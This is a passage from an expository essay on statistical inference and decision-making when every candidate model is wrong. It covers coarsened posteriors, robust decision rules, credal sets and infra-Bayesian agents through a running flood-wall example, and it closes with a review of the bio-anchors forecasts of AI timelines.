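Calibration did best overall, but it was designed to achieve this kind of coverage, and Martin is one of its inventors. SafeBayes was designed to predict well, which the comparison did not test. Calibration is also slow, because it needs a new posterior for every resample, and nobody had proved that it always gives valid intervals.

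All four methods failed in the last column, where more data made the results worse. Coverage under calibration fell from 74% with 100 observations to 24% with 400. The wrong curve put the centre of the posterior in the wrong place, and the intervals shrank around that centre as data were added. Changing the learning rate widens or narrows a posterior but does little to move its centre.

Wu and Martin got much better results when they dropped the curve and scored each possible threshold by how many patients it misclassified, using that score in place of the log-likelihood. Calibrated intervals then had 96% coverage in the same setting, while SafeBayes reached only 62%. A loss function for the one quantity the analyst wants can therefore work better than a weakened version of a bad model.

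### Capping the effective sample size

A fixed learning rate only delays concentration. At η = 0.4, the log odds between N(3,1) and N(4,1) still grow in proportion to the number of observations, so the BMA weights become just as concentrated after two and a half times as much data. To keep the weights from concentrating, the rate has to fall as the sample grows.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a rate by modeling how data get corrupted. They suppose that one candidate generated ideal data and that a small corruption turned these into the recorded data. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the ideal data being identical to the recorded data. Their coarsened posterior conditions only on the two being close, meaning that the KL divergence between their distributions is below some limit R.

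Since the analyst does not know R, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The probability that R exceeds a given divergence d is then e^(−ad). In a large sample, the ideal data closely follow the candidate that produced them, so candidate k's weight becomes

$$w_k \;\propto\; \pi_k\, e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_k)},$$

where π_k is its prior probability and p is the distribution of the recorded data. Ordinary Bayes gives approximately the same expression with n in place of a, which is why its weights concentrate. For samples of any size, Miller and Dunson approximate the coarsened posterior with a learning rate of 1/(1 + n/a). The effective sample size is then

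$$\frac{n}{1+n/a}=\frac{1}{1/n+1/a},$$

which is close to n in small samples and never exceeds a.

The next table compares the methods in the running example when the observations average 3.4. It gives the weight on N(3,1) as a fraction of the total weight on N(3,1) and N(4,1).

| Observations | Ordinary Bayes | Fixed rate of 0.4 | Coarsened, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 98% | 71% |
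| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 73% |

With a = 10, the weights settle near 73% and 27%. This blend loses about 0.016 nats per observation, compared with 0.08 for N(3,1) alone and about 0.01 for the best blend. The good result is partly luck, because the method isn't designed to find the best forecast.

Coarsening leaves some permanent doubt even when a candidate is exactly right. If the true mean were 3, the posterior probability of N(3,1) would never settle above 98.7%. The remaining doubt is small here, but it would be larger if the candidates were harder to tell apart. Like BMA and stacking, coarsening doesn't reveal when all the candidates are poor.

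In a coin example, Miller and Dunson wanted to tolerate recording errors that shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02, so they set a = 1,250. When the recorded chance of heads was 0.51, within that tolerance, ordinary Bayes eventually rejected the hypothesis of a fair coin, while the coarsened posterior continued to support it. When the recorded chance was 0.56, outside the tolerance, both rejected it.

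They also analysed the birthweights of 2,379 babies, with 71 possible predictors. Ordinary Bayes included about ten. With a = 100, which allows for errors of roughly 45 grams, the coarsened posterior typically kept only the baby's length. With a = 500, which allows for about 20 grams, it added the mother's weight and, less firmly, the length of the pregnancy. Some of the other predictors that ordinary Bayes included may be real influences, but they may also compensate for the model's faults. Gradually increasing the value of a shows which conclusions require the model to be accurate to within a few grams.

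### Guarding the decision

As in the flood wall example, a misspecified model may be good enough for one decision and not for another. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of fitting a normal distribution to data from an exponential one. In a large sample, the estimated mean will be accurate, but the estimated probability of landing in a particular interval may be far off. Watson and Holmes therefore examine how misspecification affects the choice between acts.

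The oldest cautious rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It ignores all evidence about how likely that outcome is, so a town that followed it would build a flood wall against any river that could conceivably rise high enough. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent limited the pessimism to distributions near the decision-maker's own. If π₀ is that distribution and L_a is the loss from act a, the rule is

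$$\min_a\;\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L_a].$$

The radius C sets how far from π₀ the worst case may lie. With C = 0, the rule minimises ordinary expected loss, and as C grows it approaches Wald's rule. Watson and Holmes vary the distribution only over the quantities that enter the loss, which for the town is the river's highest level next year.

Suppose the wall costs 1 unit and a level above 6 metres without a wall costs 150, which gives the earlier break-even chance of 1 in 150. Under N(3,1), the chance of such a level is 1 in 740, so going without the wall has an expected loss of 0.20. A radius of 0.08 nats around N(3,1) just reaches the true distribution, N(3.4,1), under which the expected loss is 0.70. Both losses are less than the cost of the wall, so the town should not build it under either distribution.

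But many other distributions lie within the same radius, and in some of them the whole allowance goes towards raising the chance of a flood. Under the worst, the chance of a level above 6 metres is 1 in 29, about 26 times the chance under N(3,1). The expected loss without a wall is then 5.2, so under the cautious rule the town builds a wall it does not need. If the break-even chance were 1 in 300, the cautious rule would correctly lead the town to build, whereas relying on N(3,1) would wrongly leave it without a wall because the model underestimates the chance of a flood.

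Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, point out that the guard can also be too weak. When a large sample has made the posterior very narrow, every distribution within a fixed KL distance of it is narrow too, so the decision looks robust however wrong the model is.

The flood example shows the problem if the town applies the radius to its posterior over the eight candidates instead of to its forecast of the river level. After 100 observations averaging 3.4, the posterior is so concentrated on N(3,1) that the worst reweighting within 0.08 nats moves only about 1.6% of the weight to N(4,1), which raises the chance of a flood to 1 in 590. After 1,000 observations, the worst case is 1 in 730. No reweighting can produce N(3.4,1), because it is not on the list. To guard against a bad list, the town has to vary the river forecast directly.

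Robert and Rousseau also object that the worst distribution depends on the act. A town comparing several wall designs would evaluate each under different beliefs about the same river. They accept using the worst distribution to test a given act, but find it hard to reconcile with Bayesian principles as a way to choose one.

### A penalty in place of a boundary

A fixed radius treats every distribution inside it as equally worth worrying about and ignores everything outside. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, the economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci use a gradual penalty instead. The decision-maker starts from a list of candidate models and suspects that none is exactly right. Any distribution may serve as the worst case, but it counts for less the further it lies from the nearest candidate. With KL divergence as the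 distance and a single candidate q, the adjusted loss of act a is

$$\max_{p}\,\big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[L_a]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big\}=\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{L_a/\lambda}\big].$$

A large λ represents confidence in the candidate and keeps the adjusted loss close to the ordinary expected loss, while a small λ brings it close to the worst possible loss. The exponential on the right gives extra weight to large losses, so rare disasters matter more than in an ordinary average.

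For the town, with q = N(3,1), setting λ = 100 raises the loss without a wall from 0.20 to 0.47, still less than the wall's cost of 1. Setting λ = 50 raises the loss to 1.27, so the town should build the wall.

When the list has several candidates, the rule calculates this loss under each and uses the highest. It ignores posterior weights, so the decision depends heavily on which candidates are listed. A flood is almost certain under N(8,1), so if the town left that candidate on the list, the rule would always favour the wall. The town would first have to remove the candidates that its records rule out.

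### Who sets the cap or the radius

SafeBayes and the calibration algorithm estimate a learning rate from the data, but there is no comparable procedure for setting the cap a, the radius C or the penalty λ. Miller and Dunson would welcome a way to infer the cap from data. They suggest setting it to 2σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the shift in the mean that the analyst expects misspecification to cause. In one of their simulations they chose δ by "using our knowledge of the truth", which they call cheating.

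In the running example, 100 observations averaging 3.4 suggest that N(3,1) is off by 0.4. The formula then gives a = 12.5, and the matching radius is 1/12.5 = 0.08 nats. But an analyst who has measured the error this precisely can correct it by adding a candidate with mean 3.4 or letting the mean vary. A cap or radius is most useful against errors the analyst cannot measure, and the current data are little help in choosing its size for those errors. The past errors of similar models, such as earlier flood forecasts for other rivers, are a better guide.

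KL divergence makes the judgement harder because few people have a feel for what 0.08 nats means. Robert and Rousseau think a radius can be set only case by case, and suggest putting limits on a familiar quantity where possible. The town's engineers, for example, could give the highest yearly chance of a flood they think plausible.

Another approach is to find the smallest radius that changes the decision. For the original wall, which breaks even at 1 in 150, that radius is about 0.005 nats around N(3,1). If the distribution at that distance were true, a hundred years of records would favour it over N(3,1) by only about 0.5 nats on average, or odds of 1.7 to 1. The engineers therefore cannot establish from the town's records that N(3,1) is accurate enough for this decision, and would need other evidence about how often the river rises above 6 metres.

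## Imprecise probability: working with a set of distributions

The town cannot establish from its records that N(3,1) is accurate enough for a decision about the flood wall. It could instead work with all the distributions that its evidence doesn't rule out. Some questions would then have a range of answers, and some decisions would have no single best act.

### Credal sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a collection of distributions a credal set, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around the idea in a 1991 book. Most authors require the set to be convex, which means that it also contains every blend of its members. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define the lower probability of an event A as the smallest probability that any member of the set C gives it, and the upper probability as the largest:

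$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{p\in C}p(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{p\in C}p(A)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }A).$$

If C contains N(3,1), N(4,1) and all their blends, the chance that the river rises above 5 metres lies between 0.023 and 0.159.

A range of probabilities can distinguish cases that a single number can't. A coin known to be fair has a 0.5 chance of heads. For a coin of unknown bias, the chance might be anything from 0 to 1, but a forecaster who must name one number will probably say 0.5 again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns that the ranges alone leave out information. With the unknown coin, heads and tails both range from 0 to 1, but those ranges don't show that the two probabilities sum to one under every distribution in the set.

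To learn from data, the standard method updates each member separately by Bayes' rule and drops any member that gave the data zero probability.

### Three rules for choosing an act

Suppose the town's market floods if the river rises above 5 metres, causing a loss of 100 units. The table gives the payoffs of four acts and their expected payoffs at the two ends of the credal set.

| Act | Payoff without a flood | Payoff with a flood | Expected under N(3,1) | Expected under N(4,1) |
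|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | −100 | −2.3 | −15.9 |
| Sandbags | −5 | −45 | −5.9 | −11.3 |
| Wall | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Taller wall | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing the act with the best worst-case expected payoff. Here that act is the wall, whose payoff is never below −8.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Having no defence is best when the chance of a flood is below 0.08, and the wall is best when the chance is higher. The rule excludes sandbags because they are never best. They come closest at 0.08, where their expected payoff is −8.2, compared with −8 for the other two options.

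Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an act only if some other act beats it under every distribution in the set. Here it rejects only the taller wall. Sandbags survive because they beat having no defence when the chance of a flood is above 0.083, and beat the wall when that chance is below 0.075. But if the town could use a lottery to build the wall with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing, the lottery would beat sandbags by 0.2 whatever the chance of a flood.

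At the true chance of 0.055, having no defence is the best act, with an expected payoff of −5.5. The worst-case rule lowers the town's expected payoff by 2.5 units. Levi's and Walley's rules permit both the best act and the wall, and neither helps the town choose between them.

The worst-case rule explains a common pattern of choices that no single distribution can. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. Both preferences follow from the worst-case rule, because red has a chance of exactly 1/3 while blue's could be as low as 0, and "blue or yellow" has a chance of exactly 2/3 while the chance of "red or yellow" could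 be as low as 1/3.

### Whether the set contains the truth

A credal set seems to protect against missing candidates, since the truth only has to lie somewhere inside it. This works for levels above 5 metres, where the range of 0.023 to 0.159 includes the true chance of 0.055.

The true chance of a level within 0.1 metres of 3.4 is 0.080, and no blend of the eight candidates can reach it. N(3,1) gives 0.074, N(4,1) gives 0.067, and the other six all give less than 0.074. The chance under a blend is a weighted average of the chances under its parts, so it cannot exceed 0.074. The blends' excess variance leaves too little probability near the true mean.

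Updating makes the set less reliable. Suppose the town considers every prior over N(3,1) and N(4,1) that gives each at least 10%, and the observations average 3.4.

| Observations | Posterior weight on N(3,1) | Chance of a level above 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% to 90% | 3.6% to 14.5% |
| 10 | 23% to 96% | 2.8% to 12.7% |
| 50 | 94% to 99.9% | 2.3% to 3.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2.3% |

The true chance is 5.5%, so the range contains it after 10 observations and excludes it after 50. Every member of the set is a prior over the same two candidates, and under each one the weight moves to the candidate nearer the true chance. Using a set of priors protects against a bad choice of prior, but not against a list of candidates that omits the true chance.

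### Leaving room for any distribution at all

The set has to include distributions that are not blends of the candidates. The statistician Peter Huber studied a simple way to add them, called contamination. Each member becomes a mixture that gives a share ε to some other distribution q, with no restriction on what q is. The new bounds for an event A are

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\underline{P}(A)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\varepsilon)\,\overline{P}(A)+\varepsilon.$$

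With a share of 10%, the chance of a level within 0.1 metres of 3.4 metres ranges from 0.060 to 0.166, and this range now includes the true chance of 0.080. For this event, a share of 0.7% would have been enough to include it.

For other events, a 10% share is too small. For example, N(3,1) and N(4,1) both give a 0.073 chance that the level is more than 2 metres from 3.5, but the true chance is 0.047. A 10% share lowers the bound only to 0.066, and reaching the true chance would take a 36% share. For levels still further from 3.5, the required share approaches 100%. A fixed share therefore makes the range wide enough for many questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

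It also removes a lot of useful advice. While the share stays at 10%, every event has a probability range at least ten percentage points wide, however much data the town collects. For the original flood wall, which guards against levels above 6 metres, the range becomes 0.12% to 12%. A flood without that wall costs 150 units, so under the worst-case rule the town would pay up to 18 units for a wall that saves 0.70 on average. Under maximality, it could either build or not build at any price between about 0.2 and 18. The town can tighten the range by restricting q, for instance to distributions that give such a flood a chance of at most 5%, which lowers the upper bound to 2.5%. But this requires a judgement about the unlisted possibilities, much as setting a likelihood for a catch-all does.

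Past data are only of limited help in choosing how wide the set should be. A very wide set will almost always contain the truth, so a fair test must also reward precision. For a single distribution, the log score does this and gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no score that grades a set with a single number can provide the same strict incentive.

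### When learning widens the range

Ordinary evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010. He takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

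Before the toss, the chance of heads was exactly 0.5. Once the coin has landed with the claim uppermost, it shows heads only if the claim is true. If x is the probability of the claim, then heads and "claim uppermost" occur together with probability x/2, and the claim lands uppermost with probability 1/2. The probability of heads is therefore x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed uppermost, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which has the same range. White objects that if you know your range will be 0 to 1 whatever you see, it should be 0 to 1 already.

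One reply is to imagine a group of people who each have a definite opinion about the claim. If the coin lands with the claim uppermost, someone confident of the claim should become confident of heads, and someone who doubts it should become confident of tails. They agreed about heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, though none of them has reasoned badly. The same is true of the distributions in the set. The two outcomes also lead to different sets, even though the range of probabilities for heads is the same in both. A distribution that gave the claim probability x gives heads probability x after one outcome and 1 − x after the other.

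These replies make dilation less mysterious, but a practical problem remains. Suppose you are offered a bet that wins 11 units on heads and loses 10 on tails. Before looking at the coin, you should accept the bet because it is worth 0.5 units on average. After looking, its worst-case value is −10 either way, so you refuse it under the worst-case rule. You would therefore pay up to 0.5 units to avoid looking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for someone with a single probability distribution, but only part of that result carries over to sets of distributions.

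### When the range never narrows

The opposite problem is inertia. Suppose the town refuses to say anything about the prior probability q of N(3,1), so that q can be anything from 0 to 1. After 100 observations averaging 3.4, the data favour N(3,1) over N(4,1) by about 22,000 to 1, and its posterior probability is

$$\frac{22{,}000\,q}{22{,}000\,q+(1-q)}.$$

The posterior still takes every value from 0 to 1. For example, a prior of 1 in 22,000 gives a posterior of about one half. For any number of observations, the set contains a prior extreme enough to cancel their effect.

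Walley accepted this for complete ignorance and noted that evidence can still narrow sets that represent slightly less than complete ignorance. The range of 10% to 90% in the earlier table, for example, narrows quickly. But stopping at 10% is hard to justify if the set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia is a general problem for this way of choosing the set. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it.

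Another remedy is to drop priors that predicted the data very badly. If the town discards every q under which the data were less than a hundredth as probable as under the best q, it keeps only values of at least about 0.01. The posterior probability of N(3,1) then ranges from 99.6% to 100%. This removes the inertia, but it also restores the unjustified certainty that N(3,1) is correct, because faster learning from a list that omits the truth makes the set converge on a wrong candidate sooner.

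*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews methods that start from complete ignorance and use neither a prior nor Bayes' rule. They measure how compatible the data are with each parameter value, and they guarantee a limit on the error rate over repeated samples. The basic version solves the problem of inertia but not misspecification, because it assumes that some distribution in the statistical model generated the data.

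### Caution and paralysis

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise beliefs lead people to turn down free money. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from −10 to 15, and a person who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both. This cannot happen with a single probability, because the two expected values add to 5 and at least one must be positive.

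Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise beliefs could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* and work by other philosophers showed that this is false, and Elga acknowledged it. The worst-case rule forbids refusing both if you apply it to whole plans, since the worst case is 5 for taking both and 0 for refusing both. But you have to know in advance that the second bet is coming, and people making a series of real decisions often don't know what comes next.

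Maximality permits refusing both bets. Some of its defenders accept this because they think the evidence doesn't always support a ranking of the options. The rule can still leave a person with many permitted acts. In a thesis that applies imprecise probability to climate decisions, Bradley concludes that choice under such severe uncertainty is "inevitably difficult".

### Agents who are unaware of many possibilities

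The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni defends imprecise beliefs for people who want to improve the distant future but have never thought of most of the consequences of their acts, so that their catch-all is very large. DiGiovanni argues that they should not assign exact expected values to their options, and that they should not force themselves to rank the options by best guess where they understand the consequences only roughly.

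One of DiGiovanni's examples is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hold back only the careful developers. Suppose someone weighs these arguments and cannot say which effect is more likely. If they thought the two equally likely, even slight evidence should make them favor one. But they may reasonably remain undecided when the number of signatures on a letter supporting a pause rises from 34,000 to 40,000. A set of distributions can represent this, because after a small shift in every distribution, a pause may still raise the probability of catastrophe under some and lower it under others.

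DiGiovanni objects that the weights for averaging the set into one distribution would need a justification too, and that the same uncertainty usually returns when people try to choose them. Even if a person could name a number when forced to, it does not follow that the number should guide them otherwise. If maximality permits several acts, a person can choose among them on other grounds, such as a duty to address wrongs that are happening now. DiGiovanni grants that the endpoints of a range are also somewhat arbitrary but holds that a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

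A chess program is a counterexample to the idea that unawareness rules out best guesses. It cannot foresee every consequence of a move, yet it plays well by searching for a while and then choosing the move that looks best. Its designers can measure how often a deeper search reverses a shallow judgement, and they can check its estimates against the results of finished games. People trying to influence the distant future have no comparable record. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to them than to a town with decades of flood data, although even they would need some reason to think that unforeseen effects are large enough to reverse their ranking of the options.

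### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The blends of N(3,1) and N(4,1) excluded the truth because each blend specifies a full distribution for the river's yearly maximum, and part of that distribution is wrong. A hypothesis can avoid this error by leaving out details that would be wrong. For example, "the average yearly maximum is between 3 and 4 metres" is true of the river, and its credal set contains N(3.4,1) along with every other distribution whose mean is in that range.

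Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision built from hypotheses of this kind. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They developed it for agents that cannot include the true environment among their hypotheses. A household robot, for instance, is part of the world it has to model, and so are people who react to it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy suggest that such a robot could use ordinary probabilities for its own movements and for objects, and a set of distributions for what people do.

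Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied learning with such hypotheses in a repeated game. A bandit is a problem in which an agent chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one it chose. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. In each round the agent chooses an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary can change its choice every round and can react to what the agent has done. The value of a hypothesis, and the agent's regret over T rounds, are

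$$V_h=\max_x\,\min_{p\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_p[r],\qquad R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

where r is the reward and h* is the true hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the best level that h* can guarantee.

This guarantee requires at least one hypothesis on the list to be true, in the sense that the actual distributions always lie within its sets, though it may be incomplete. The hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this requirement, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that the guarantee then holds for the one with the highest value. The guarantee is still weak if none of the true hypotheses is informative. For example, the statement about the river's average level is of little use for the market because, if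 levels cannot fall below zero, it allows the chance of a level above 5 metres to be anything up to 80%.

The benchmark can also be easy to beat. Suppose an agent knows only that one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The guaranteed value is 0.4. If the actual probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, an agent that always chooses the second arm beats the benchmark, even though the first arm is better. Appel and Kosoy prefer this benchmark to the best action in hindsight because in some environments, any agent that competes with the best action in hindsight has regret that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

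Their algorithm is too slow for practical use in general. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that can be solved efficiently, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome, and the possible arms and outcomes each form a ball. They proved a regret bound of roughly T^(2/3) over T rounds for this case, which the language model GPT-6 Astra improved to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the average shortfall from about 0.01 to 0.001 per round. Even small extensions, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional form of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them.

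Infra-Bayesianism also changes the rule for updating a set of distributions. Ordinary updating discards what would have happened if the evidence had been different, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule stores the value of those outcomes with each distribution. In White's example, suppose the agent plans to accept the bet whichever side lands up. If a distribution gives the claim probability x, betting after the claim appears adds 10.5x − 5 to the plan's expected value, and betting after the denial appears adds 5.5 − 10.5x, for a total of 0.5 whatever x is. When the claim appears, the agent therefore still values accepting at 0.5. Refusing would leave only the stored 5.5 − 10.5x, which is −5 at worst, so the agent keeps to its plan and has no reason to pay to avoid seeing which side landed up.

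### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind for simple reinforcement learning problems, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. When given a single distribution instead of a set, their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four standard bandit problems.

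They then used the two arms with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, and let the chances change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm. At worst it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chooses the first can lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose the second, so the test shows mainly that the infra-Bayesian agent needs no prior to make that choice.

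Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing 1 dollar. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tested how it evaluates policies, not how it handles missing hypotheses.

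In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher probability also had a trap, a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The reported losses imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. The table shows results for the Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows everything about the world.

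| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian because it almost always chose the arm that gave less reward.

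Both agents' hypotheses included the safe and the risky world, so this experiment tested a bad prior, not a missing candidate. The prior also had to be very bad, because with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, a Bayesian who knows which arm yields more should avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. So far, the agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which one choice does not affect the next.

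### Letting the evidence set the width

The infra-Bayesian agent paid so much for caution in safe worlds because its set stayed equally wide whatever it saw. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the width depend on how much evidence there is about the case at hand. Their method gives a classifier, such as one that sorts medical images into types, a separate credal set for each new input. It counts the training examples, weighting each by its similarity to the new input, and calls the total e. If p̂ is the mix of labels among those weighted examples, the set consists of every distribution p with

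$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e},$$

where α, between 0 and 1, controls how implausible a distribution must be before the method excludes it. The set is wide when few similar examples exist and shrinks as they accumulate.

The same idea applies to accident counts. Suppose a stretch of road has had no crashes, and we call a crash probability per trip plausible if it makes that record at least a tenth as likely as a probability of zero does. The plausible values range from zero to 21% after 10 trips, and from zero to 2.3% after 100. An estimate based only on the observed frequency would be zero in both cases.

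Löhr and colleagues combine credal sets with a rule that minimises the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%, under the least favourable distribution in the set. In a simulated driving task, a short route had a higher expected reward than a detour but led to a crash in about 27% of drives. An agent that followed expected reward always took the short route. An agent that tried to avoid the worst losses but trusted observed frequencies also took it until the data included enough crashes. The agent with credal sets had no crashes at any sample size, but it gave up some expected reward, as the rule is designed to do.

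They also tested the method on images of human tissue that they had corrupted to different degrees. It matched or beat competing methods on the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses, with little increase in the average loss. On images of blood cells, its sets widened as corruption made the classifier less accurate, while those of other credal methods barely changed.

For a fixed list of labels, these sets can include any distribution over the labels, so no candidate distribution is missing the way N(3.4,1) was in the river example. But if an image shows a disease that is not on the list, every distribution in the set gives that disease zero probability. The width of a set also depends on the classifier's own measure of similarity, so the set will be too narrow if that measure places an unfamiliar case close to familiar ones. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can come with a formal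 guarantee.

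## Averaging models of AI timelines

Forecasters of AI timelines have no similar past cases from which to set the width of a forecast or the weight of a model. Most of them average several models of when AI will first reach some level of ability, such as doing all the work of a software engineer, and choose the weights by judgement.

### Six guesses from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted the best-known forecast of this kind. It concerned transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

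Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The short horizon runs from a second to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

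Cotra divided 90% of the probability among these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. A summary by the research group Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. The blog post *Biological Anchors* (2022) reverses those two weights and agrees on the rest. The difference hardly matters, because the middle of the distribution falls in the medium-horizon anchor either way. Cotra's estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

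### The growth rate that all six shared

Cotra converted amounts of computation into dates by forecasting the growth of effective computation, which counts both the computation a developer can buy and how efficiently algorithms use it. All six anchors relied on much the same forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the rate estimated from later data was 10.7-fold. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the lower rate and just under 10 at the higher one.

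The table applies both rates to Epoch AI's figures for the anchors, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's model, which capped spending and technical progress and so gave later dates for the most demanding anchors.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
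| Short horizon | 15% or 20% | 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 20% or 15% | 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon anchor from 2041 to 2031. Changing only the weights, with growth left at 3.6-fold, could also bring the median near 2031, but it would require putting about half the weight or more on the lifetime anchor. Cotra considered that anchor, and its very low requirement, the least likely. The forecast would then have been about right while still relying on the wrong growth rate.

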